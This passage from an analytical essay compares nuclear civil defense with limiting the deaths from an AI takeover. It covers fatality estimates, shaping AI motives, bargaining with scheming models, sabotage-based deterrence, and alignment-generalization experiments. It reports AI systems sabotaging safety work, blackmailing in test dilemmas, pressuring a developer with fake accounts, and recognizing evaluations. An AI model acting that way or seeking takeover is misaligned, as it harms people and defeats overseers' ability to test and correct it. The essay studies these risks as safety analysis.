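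Greenblatt replied that he meant a different kind of caring, in which a system would give up a small fraction of its resources however many it had. He thinks people often care this way and that few, for example, would kill the inhabitants of another planet to gain one more galaxy. Another critic answered that a very advanced system was unlikely to share this human habit of ignoring scale.

A slight preference does not guarantee any spending, as the critics say, but Greenblatt correctly notes that some motives do not depend on the size of the alternative. Nobody has good evidence about which kind of motive a very advanced system would have. If the chance that a weak motive suffices were 35 percent instead of 70 percent, and nothing else saved people, the chance that industrial growth killed most of them would rise from 25 percent to as much as 65 percent.

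Greenblatt later became somewhat less optimistic. He put the chance of industrial growth killing more than half of humanity at perhaps 35 percent, and of its causing something like extinction at perhaps 25 percent. With his other figures unchanged, the overall chance of extinction would be roughly a third.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect a takeover to kill everyone, and they also doubt that an AI that cared a little about humans would give any survivors a good life. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that the AI's other preferences would distort its concern. It might edit people to suit its tastes, or grant their wishes so literally that they destroyed themselves. This is a stronger argument against a happy outcome than against survival, although Greenblatt counts some drastic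 changes made to people without their consent as deaths.

Other critics think Greenblatt underestimates how many people would be killed during the takeover. A system only slightly more capable than humanity would be vulnerable to a counterattack, which it might prevent by causing a pandemic or nuclear war. Greenblatt answers that human coups usually kill few people, that mass killing could provoke resistance, and that the system might do better to gain power gradually. The comparison with coups is weak because coup leaders need people to govern, and an AI system might not.

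A milder system might still kill people because it could not be sure they were harmless. A commenter on Greenblatt's *Reducing the probability that AI takeover involves violent conflict* observed that a system which gave people's welfare 0.1 percent of its concern would also have to be 99.9 percent sure that they posed no threat to its other goals before sparing them. Greenblatt agreed that this was a problem. The system could monitor everyone instead, but perhaps not at first. By one estimate in the same discussion, an early system running on about as much computing power as was used to train it could process only about five tokens, or roughly four words, per person per minute.

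Greenblatt thinks that, on typical views, people should act much the same whether a takeover would kill 25 or 90 percent of humanity, and whether the chance of extinction is 10 or 90 percent. Even if everyone survived, they would have lost control of the future. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* describes such an outcome, in which people live comfortably but can never have more than a tiny share of the universe's resources.

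There is good reason to prevent a takeover whichever estimate is right, but the estimates matter more to someone deciding whether to fund efforts to limit the harm from one. Work on an AI system's motives would save nobody if the system would spare people anyway, or if it would kill them whatever its developers did. Such work is most useful if small differences in training could determine which happens.

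### Shaping an AI system's motives in advance

The idea of making failure less bad dates from about 2016, when Center on Long-Term Risk's *Suffering-focused AI safety* proposed "fail-safe" measures, which would make an AI system cause less suffering if people lost control of it. Lukas Finnveden, an analyst now at Redwood Research, set out a research program of this kind in Forethought's *Project Ideas*. Researchers would vary a model's training data and methods, measure how its "personality" changed, and look for traits that lasted in unfamiliar situations. One such trait would be a wish for people to get what they themselves want.

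This could work only if developers failed to make a system accept human control but succeeded in giving it some lasting concern for people. Finnveden thinks that is possible because willingness to accept correction might be unusually hard to instill, while mild concern might be common under some kinds of training. But developers cannot test how a system would behave after they lost control of it, so they could not be sure that its concern would last. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that it would survive once the system began to reflect on its goals and modify itself.

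Finnveden also suggests that, as a last resort, a company could train several models in different ways, test them and deploy the one with the best traits. He expects this would always carry a large risk of failure, partly because the models might detect what the testers wanted to see. Another possibility is to treat AI systems well now, in case they learn a sense of fairness from people and later treat people well in return.

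A related proposal aims to prevent spite, meaning a desire to frustrate others' wishes for its own sake. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* explains that training might produce spite if developers keep whichever model scores highest against its rivals, since this may reward models for harming the rivals. A model might also copy vengeful behavior from people, or gain from a reputation for retaliating at any cost. Developers could instead score models on absolute performance, remove some zero-sum games from training, and filter spiteful examples out of the data.

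These changes appear to take little effort, and they could prevent outcomes worse than death. If alignment failed, they would help only if training still predictably influenced the system's final goals. If a system's early motives shape its later ones, developers would have to know which early motives lead to spite. Otherwise, the choice of what to reward would have to affect the final goals. The Center's researchers were not confident that either condition would hold. They also warned that a less spiteful system might be easier for others to exploit, though this matters less if the system is misaligned anyway.

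*AI things that are perhaps as important as human controlled* gives a reason for caution about all this work. Its author wants more research on influencing AI systems that escape control, but guesses that there is so little because the subject really is less important than keeping control.

### Making deals with misaligned systems

People might also bargain with AI systems whose aims differ from their own. In Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers*, Stastny, Järviniemi and Shlegeris imagine a system that secretly wants power but has less than a 1 percent chance of getting much of it. Its developers will soon replace it with a more capable system that may have different goals, so it has little to lose by helping people.

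The developers would promise to donate money to a foundation whose trustees represented the AI system's interests. In return, the system would reveal its misalignment, stop sabotaging safety research and report security flaws. The foundation would hold most of the money until people had better tools for checking whether the system had kept its side of the deal. This deal is mainly prevention, because it is meant to stop a later system from taking over.

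The price depends on how the system feels about risk. If a system with a 50 percent chance of taking over the universe valued every unit of resources equally, people would have to offer it more than half the universe. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training systems to value each additional dollar less than the one before, using this formula for how much a system values wealth w:

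value = 1 − e^(−αw)

A larger α makes the system more cautious. Suppose a failed rebellion leaves it with nothing. If r is its estimate of the chance that a rebellion would succeed, and q its estimate of the chance that people would pay, it cooperates when the payment exceeds

(1/α) × ln(q / (q − r))

With α at 0.01, r at 50 percent and q at 51 percent, the required payment is about $394. If the system trusted people more and put q at 90 percent, $81 would be enough. If α were 10,000 times smaller, the $394 payment would rise to about $3.94 million, which might still be a bargain.

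This approach fails with a system that is almost certain it would win, because no payment works if q is below r. It also assumes that developers who failed to teach a system the right goals could still teach it caution. Forethought thinks they might, because many degrees of caution would be good enough and caution is easy to reward accurately.

Trust is the problem that comes up most often. Developers control nearly everything an AI system sees, and they regularly put systems in fictional situations to test them, so a system could easily mistake a real offer for another test. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* favors limits on lying to AI systems for this reason. People would also struggle to verify some of the system's promises, such as not to seize power later.

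*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* adds that a single company has no authority to give away humanity's future resources. AI progress might also be so fast that developers would have little time to bargain between building the first system worth paying and the first one too powerful to accept a deal. The essay therefore favors deals that both sides can complete and check soon, such as paying for evidence of past sabotage. But Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* points out that a system expecting payment for evidence of its scheming might scheme more and keep the evidence to sell.

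One early experiment gives limited encouragement. Greenblatt and Kyle Fish of Anthropic let the model Claude 3 Opus object to tasks, and in some cases offered up to $4,000 for causes it chose. When they offered a deal, the model accepted more than 75 percent of the time, and they paid. But offering money changed its behavior no more than letting it take its objection to Fish, who leads Anthropic's work on model welfare. The result suggests that a model may respond to an offer, but not that money would persuade a system with a real chance of taking power.

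A different deal would limit the harm of the takeover itself. Greenblatt suggests in *Reducing the probability that AI takeover involves violent conflict* that people and a misaligned system might negotiate a transfer of power instead of fighting. This could save hundreds of millions or even billions of lives if the system cared at least slightly about people and fighting was otherwise its easiest route to power. But opening negotiations would reveal the system's intentions, and it might be much more likely to win if it struck first.

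## Where does the nuclear comparison hold for AI takeover, and where does it fail?

The nuclear record supports looking for cheap ways to limit the harm of an AI takeover, but it gives little support for building shelters against one. Once an AI system had effectively all power, people's survival would depend on what it wanted, because no physical protection could stop it from killing them. Survivors would also have less to hope for than survivors of a nuclear war, because they might never regain control of their future.

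Researchers have published little that compares the two cases point by point, so the verdicts below are the author's inferences from the evidence about each case. The calculations about AI use invented numbers, except where they start from a published estimate.

### Critics of the comparison

In May 2023, hundreds of leading figures in AI signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, a Stanford research center on international security, objects to comparing AI with the sudden effects of a nuclear attack. It warns that the comparison could revive the all-or-nothing thinking behind some of the worst dangers of the arms race. It suggests nuclear winter as a better model, because AI is more likely to disrupt global systems in complex and uncertain ways, as AI-made disinformation already does.

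The criticism is strongest if people lose control gradually. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe how companies and armies could hand one decision after another to AI because competitors who do so move faster, until switching the systems off would destroy people's livelihoods. Without an attack, there would be no warning and no crisis for officials to announce, so a plan like crisis relocation would never start.

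A sudden takeover is closer to the nuclear case, but all-or-nothing thinking is a danger there too. Someone who assumes that every takeover kills everyone has no reason to ask whether preparation could save anyone. Kahn used his list of "tragic but distinguishable postwar states" to counter the same kind of thinking about nuclear war, and Greenblatt's estimates of deaths from a takeover help counter it for AI.

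### Are there cheap first steps?

In the Pentagon's 1964 figures, the first 70 million shelter spaces would have cost about $4 per life saved, and the last blast shelters about $1,480. Work on limiting harm after an AI takeover has received little money, so it may still offer low-cost options like those first spaces. Gruetzemacher lists only about ten papers and frameworks on managing a loss of control, and most of the directly relevant ones had appeared within the past year.

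The first shelter spaces were cheap because the basements already existed, and officials only had to find, mark and stock them. The nearest AI equivalent to those basements is the training developers already do. *Teaching Claude Why*, an Anthropic study (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), found that 3 million tokens of text improved a model's behavior as much as 85 million tokens of a different kind. The training was meant to prevent misbehavior, not to influence how a system would treat people after a takeover, but the result suggests that adding a trait to a model can cost very little when the developer is already training it.

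The important difference is that planners in 1964 knew concrete absorbs gamma rays, whereas nobody knows whether any kind of training would make a victorious AI system spare people. Suppose a research project on such training has a one-in-20 chance of working, and success would cut deaths in a takeover by 10 percent. The expected reduction in deaths is then 0.5 percent. Spending the same money on prevention would match that if it lowered the chance of takeover from 10 percent to 9.95 percent.

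That standard is low enough that a project costing a few million dollars might meet it, but a program costing billions would have to do far better. The shelter precedent therefore supports funding some early experiments, but gives no reason to expect a large program to be worth the money.

Few researchers have tried to make progress in the field so far, so its small size is not convincing evidence that nothing in it works. It would be convincing if many had tried and given up.

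### Could an AI system cancel the protection?

The Soviet Union could often cancel out American defenses for less than they cost to build, though it still had to pay for the missiles. The attacker's advantage over physical protection would be even greater once an AI system had completed a takeover than it was in 1964. The system could break into a shelter or cut off its water at almost no cost, and people could not respond by building more shelters because the system would control the factories.

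Fallout shelters did best on cost of the Cold War measures, but even they are a poor model for surviving an AI takeover. Shelters work against fallout because it fades within weeks. Greenblatt thinks people would be most likely to die from an AI system's industrial growth, which might boil the oceans. Those conditions would get worse with time, and people would run out of stored food long before the oceans cooled.

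Survival would then depend on the system's motives. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* estimates that preserving the Earth would probably take less than a billionth of the resources the system could eventually use. Keeping people only as digital copies of their minds might take about a trillionth.

Influencing an AI system's motives might avoid the problem of an adversary cancelling out each defense. Soviet leaders wanted to be able to destroy American cities, so each American defense gave them a reason to counter it. An AI system that cared somewhat about people would have no similar reason to get around its own concern for them.

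Competition among AI systems could bring the problem back. If two systems each double their industry every month and one pauses for a month to move people to safety, it will end up with half as much industry as its rival. It would give up far more than a billionth of what it wants by sparing people, and it might lose everything if the rival attacked. Greenblatt lists such a race as one reason that slight concern might not be enough.

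Small motives could also be harmful. A commenter on Greenblatt's notes observed that a system that acts on faint preferences might kill everyone on Earth by acting on a faint wish to make the economy grow, save the ecosystem or make the Earth beautiful. Greenblatt replied that he had allowed for this, and that keeping people alive would take few resources even for a system that destroyed the Earth. His reply works if the system also has some concern for people. Researchers trying to influence motives would have to instill that concern without adding a distorted version of it.

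Physical protection could still save many lives before a takeover was complete. This table separates the cases.

| Situation | Food stocks, shelters and backup systems | Influence on motives |
|---|---|---|
| People can still stop the attempt | Could save people from the attack or from an emergency shutdown | Might make the attempt less violent |
| The takeover is complete and the system cares slightly about people | Little use, since the system decides who lives | Could decide whether people survive |
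| The takeover is complete and the system does not care about people | Might delay deaths briefly | Has already failed |

The first row could matter a lot, especially with weaker AI systems, which might need to kill many people to take over. Greenblatt notes that some measures could reduce deaths from failed attempts even if they did not stop a takeover in the long run.

Gruetzemacher's safeguards, such as robots that stop unless a human authorizes them to continue, are a more ambitious answer to the claim that physical protection would fail. They draw on work at RAND by Vermeer and Heitzenrater, whose security designs would push an AI system toward methods with a significant chance of failure or detection, such as persuading people to help it. These safeguards could make a takeover harder to complete, so they are mainly prevention. They would not protect people from a system that had already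 taken over, because it would control the hardware.

### Would expecting to be spared make developers careless?

In the Pentagon's main example, a full fallout shelter program would have reduced expected deaths unless it raised the chance of war by more than about 46 percent. The Soviet record suggests that shelters built in peacetime had little effect on that chance. In the AI case, the developers and governments that build the systems are the ones that might take more risks.

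Hendrycks and colleagues expect governments in an AI race to accept a lot of risk. They think reasoning like that behind the Cold War phrase "Better dead than Red" could lead officials to accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI rather than fall behind a rival. By contrast, before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million.

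Research on limiting the harm from an AI takeover could fail to reduce expected deaths if it led governments to accept a higher chance of takeover. Suppose a government would accept at most a 10 percent chance of a takeover that killed half of humanity. If research lowered the average death toll to 40 percent of humanity, the government could use the same reasoning to accept a 12.5 percent chance. Expected deaths would be 5 percent of humanity in both cases.

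Real governments are unlikely to make such a precise trade. Officials do not know the chance of a takeover to within a few percentage points. More important, a government that builds a dangerous system to gain power, or to keep a rival from gaining it, would have no power after an AI takeover even if all its citizens lived. In 1966, Harold Brown similarly doubted that cutting American deaths to 60 million would make a nuclear war acceptable.

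The danger would grow if companies used such research to justify releasing their products. A developer might argue that a system was safe enough because it would probably treat people well even if it escaped. The nuclear finding therefore holds fairly well for quiet research, but could fail if developers treated the research as a safeguard.

Deals with AI systems, unlike shelters, are mainly meant to make catastrophe less likely. They may be especially useful with impatient systems, which value the near future far more than the distant future. Greenblatt thinks such systems would gain less from a takeover and would be more willing to accept an offer. But an impatient system would also be less willing to slow its industry to spare people. Deals might therefore work best with some of the systems that are least likely to spare people out of slight concern for them.

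Gruetzemacher expects preparations for an emergency shutdown to discourage a takeover attempt by making its outcome less certain. But an AI system that expected people to be much better prepared next year would have a reason to act this year, much as a government might attack if it saw its enemy evacuating its cities. Offering the system something in return for waiting might reduce that pressure.

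### Why people could not deter a superior AI system

Nuclear deterrence required weapons that could survive a first strike and an opponent that knew about them and feared them. People would have no such weapons after a completed takeover. An AI system might be deterred by a threat to its data centers or power supply, but people could make that threat only before the takeover was complete.

Even then the threat might be hard to believe, because shutting down power grids would kill many people. In that respect it would resemble the American promise to risk nuclear war over West Berlin. The threat would also become less credible as people came to depend on AI for food, medicine and defense. A capable system could prepare for a shutdown by leaving copies of itself elsewhere. Perhaps each side could ruin the other for a while, but the balance of power would keep shifting toward the AI system.

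People could instead try to keep AI systems dependent on human workers. If power stations and chip factories could not run without them, a system that killed everyone would eventually stop running too. Nobody would have to decide to retaliate, so a false alarm could not start a disaster. But this would protect only the workers the system needed, and only until robots could do their work.

*Superintelligence Strategy* does propose a form of deterrence, called mutual assured AI malfunction, but it is between rival states. If one state rushed to build an AI system powerful enough to dominate the others, its rivals would sabotage the project. They would have two reasons to do so, because the state might lose control of the system or might keep control and use it against them. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of measures:

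1. Spies find out what the project is doing.
2. Hackers or insiders secretly damage its training runs.
3. Open cyberattacks disable the data center or its power plant.
4. Missiles or bombs destroy them.
5. The conflict spreads to other targets.

They think cyberattacks would usually be enough, and that a state could not protect its project well because no defense can currently stop hypersonic missiles from hitting above-ground data centers. An underground center would take three to five times as long to build and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars.

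Several of their recommendations come directly from the Cold War. States would agree not to fortify their data centers, much as the ABM Treaty limited missile defenses. They would also build the data centers far from cities and allow inspections so that rivals could tell a dangerous project from an ordinary AI service.

Despite its name, the proposal is closer to counterforce than to assured destruction. Assured destruction threatens punishment after an attack, and a hidden submarine can deliver it at any time. Sabotage depends on finding the target and has to succeed before the rival's project does, so each side may feel pressure to act early. Governments can easily misjudge what a rival is building, as American planners did when they mistook the Tallinn complex for a missile defense. A state that feared sabotage could also hide its project or speed it up. Inspections would reduce these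 dangers if governments agreed to them.

This kind of deterrence is aimed at governments. It could make a takeover less likely by delaying the most capable systems, though Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect the standoff to last for decades. It would not restrain a system that had already escaped.

### Would the work compete with prevention?

Civil defense took little money from preventing nuclear war, partly because it was cheap and partly because the government funded deterrence first. Nobody has secured prevention of an AI takeover in the same way. The UK AI Security Institute, which tests new models for the British government, states in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that "alignment is not solved." Money spent on limiting the harm of a takeover could therefore come out of prevention that still needs it, so the reassuring nuclear result applies poorly to AI takeover.

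Skilled people may be scarcer than money. Denkenberger and colleagues' 2022 comparison assumed that doubling AI safety work would take 500 more researchers, which implies that the field had about 500 at the time. If ten of those already in the field had switched to harm limitation, prevention would have lost 2 percent of its researchers. The field has since grown, but losing a few unusually able people may still set prevention back by more than their share of the field.

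Some projects could help both to prevent an AI takeover and to make one less deadly. Examples include research on whether training can give a model lasting concern for people and an experiment on whether a model keeps its side of a deal. McNamara also had forces that could serve two purposes, but an officer could fire each missile at only one target, while researchers can use the same finding for both purposes.

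Food stocks and backup power would take even less from prevention, because emergency planners and engineers would do most of that work. The projects most likely to draw AI safety researchers away from prevention are those useful only after a takeover, such as a study of which traits would lead an AI that had taken over to leave people some land.

Public attention is harder to predict. The shelter boom of 1961 seems to have frightened more people than it reassured, and talk of surviving an AI takeover might do the same. But one episode is weak evidence, and AI companies could be better at reassuring people than shelter salesmen were.

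### What would survival be worth?

Kahn's table gave the number of years the economy would need to recover from each death toll. An AI takeover would have no such recovery time if people could never regain control. Survivors of a nuclear war might have lived in misery, but they could have rebuilt their towns and chosen new governments, whereas people spared by an AI system might live comfortably but never again make an important decision about their future. Gruetzemacher notes that permanent loss of control would not always cause extinction, but its effects would last indefinitely.

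Survival could also take strange forms. According to Greenblatt, a system with only slight concern for people might keep them in a shelter while it destroyed the natural world. It might also scan their brains and keep them as software, especially if they agreed. He does not count such scans as deaths if people would accept them on reflection.

The value of harm limitation therefore depends on how bad losing control would be even if nobody died. Suppose harm limitation would cut the average share of people killed in a takeover from 50 percent, Greenblatt's guess, to 40 percent. If a takeover killed everyone, part of the loss would come from losing control and the rest from the deaths. The first column of this table shows the share from losing control.

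| Share of the worst loss due to losing control | Cut in the average loss | Matching chance of takeover, down from 10% | Increase in the chance of takeover that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8.0% | 25% |
| Half | 7% | 9.3% | 7% |
| 90% | 1% | 9.9% | 1% |

In the last row, prevention could match the benefit by reducing risk by a tiny amount, and an equally slight increase in carelessness would cancel the benefit. People who care mostly about humanity's long-term future are likely to be near that row. Nixon took a similar view of nuclear war when he discounted the extra survivors. The view is more plausible for an AI takeover, which by definition includes a permanent loss of control.

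Kahn's argument for counting every life still has force. Ten percent of humanity is about 800 million people, and most of them would want to survive. Someone who gives great weight to people alive today can reasonably use the first row.

A takeover could also be worse than extinction, for instance if a spiteful system kept people alive to make them suffer. Suppose that 25 percent of takeovers end in extinction and another 1 percent end in an outcome 20 times as bad as extinction. Halving that 1 percent would then do as much good as cutting the chance of extinction from 25 percent to 15 percent. Cold War planners had no similar reason to work on damage limitation. These numbers are invented and the argument depends heavily on them, but it could justify work on preventing spite even for someone who thought mere survival was worth little.

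### Can anyone test the preparations beforehand?

The United States never tested its shelters or evacuation plans in full, but researchers could test parts of them. Families built shelters in field trials, and engineers measured how much radiation the walls absorbed. Hendrycks and colleagues warn of a similar problem with AI systems that design their own successors, because nobody can repeatedly test the later stages of that process on a large scale without risking disaster. They warn that people may get only one chance to keep control.

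Researchers can test whether values trained in one setting carry over to another, which is currently the easiest part of harm limitation to test. Kutasov and colleagues gave an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, several kinds of extra training. They then measured how often it did something harmful in fictional dilemmas where it could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime.

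| Extra training | Harmful behavior |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 30 million tokens of similar dilemmas, in which the model behaves well | 15% |
| A similar amount, with the model also reasoning about its ethics | About 3% |
| About 85 million tokens of dilemmas with such reasoning | About 1% |
| 3 million tokens in which the model advises people on their own ethical dilemmas | About 1% |

The last result is the most encouraging for anyone who hopes to influence motives. The model learned by giving advice, but it also behaved better when it faced a dilemma and had to act, and it did better on a broader assessment. The quality of the reasoning seems to have mattered. When the researchers did not have Claude rewrite the advice to fit Anthropic's constitution, the company's statement of how Claude should behave, the rate of harmful behavior rose to 19 percent.

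In another experiment, researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories of AI systems behaving well. Its blackmail rate fell from 65 percent to 19 percent, although the stories were not about blackmail. Improvements from this kind of training also lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for good results.

The same study shows how a developer who looked only at one test could wrongly conclude that a problem was solved. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorted to blackmail after training on dilemmas like those in the blackmail test. But in unfamiliar situations, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had trained with the broader methods.

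Other research has produced conflicting results. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes training models on documents about either well-behaved or badly behaved AI systems. The choice of documents affected behavior on tests close to the training material but made little difference in ordinary conversation. On tasks where the models acted as agents, neither group differed from models without the extra training. Another team at OpenAI used reinforcement learning to reward beneficial traits and found that seemingly unrelated behavior improved too. Those models were also harder to push toward harm through hostile prompts or further training.

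Jack Lindsey, whose team at Anthropic studies what happens inside AI models, wrote in December that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts (*Interpretability team priorities update*, 2026). These findings show that trained values can carry over to new situations, but nobody can yet reliably predict when they will.

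A completed takeover would be further from the training data than any of these tests, because the system would be far more capable than the models in the experiments, might have modified itself, and would no longer face correction. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), an Anthropic researcher who posts as evhub considers most current models fairly well aligned but remains very worried about future ones. Kutasov and colleagues also call aligning superintelligent systems an unsolved problem. Planners could expect a shelter wall to block gamma rays in a war as it had in a test, but researchers know of no law that would keep an AI system's concern for people constant.

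An incident in July 2026 shows why good answers from a model are not enough evidence that it will behave well. During an AISI test of hacking ability, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure an outside developer to accept harmful code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it attacked were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar results.

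This weakens the case for plans that rely on an AI having a small amount of concern for people. A model can recognize that an action would hurt people and still take it in pursuit of another goal. Critics of Greenblatt's estimate expect the same of a more powerful system, which might prefer that people live but never act on that preference.

Models also increasingly recognize tests, which shelters could not do. AISI found that a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in nearly every case that it might be in an alignment evaluation, though this does not prove that the suspicion changed its behavior. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites a more worrying figure from Anthropic. In 43 percent of audit transcripts, readings of the model's internal activity suggested that awareness of a test had shaped one of its choices, compared with 32 to 36 percent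 for three other recent models. But Anthropic said little about how large the effect was, or whether it made the model behave better or worse.

Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they had tested, but they disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they detected that they were being tested.

The difference matters to anyone relying on test results. Suppose that a safe model always passes, and that a dangerous model passes only when it recognizes the test. If the dangerous model recognizes one test in ten, a single pass multiplies the odds that the model is safe by ten. If it recognizes nine in ten, a pass raises those odds by only 11 percent, and ten separate passes would not quite triple them. Lindsey's team is trying to monitor models' internal activity, which could help reveal when a model is behaving well only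 because it suspects a test.
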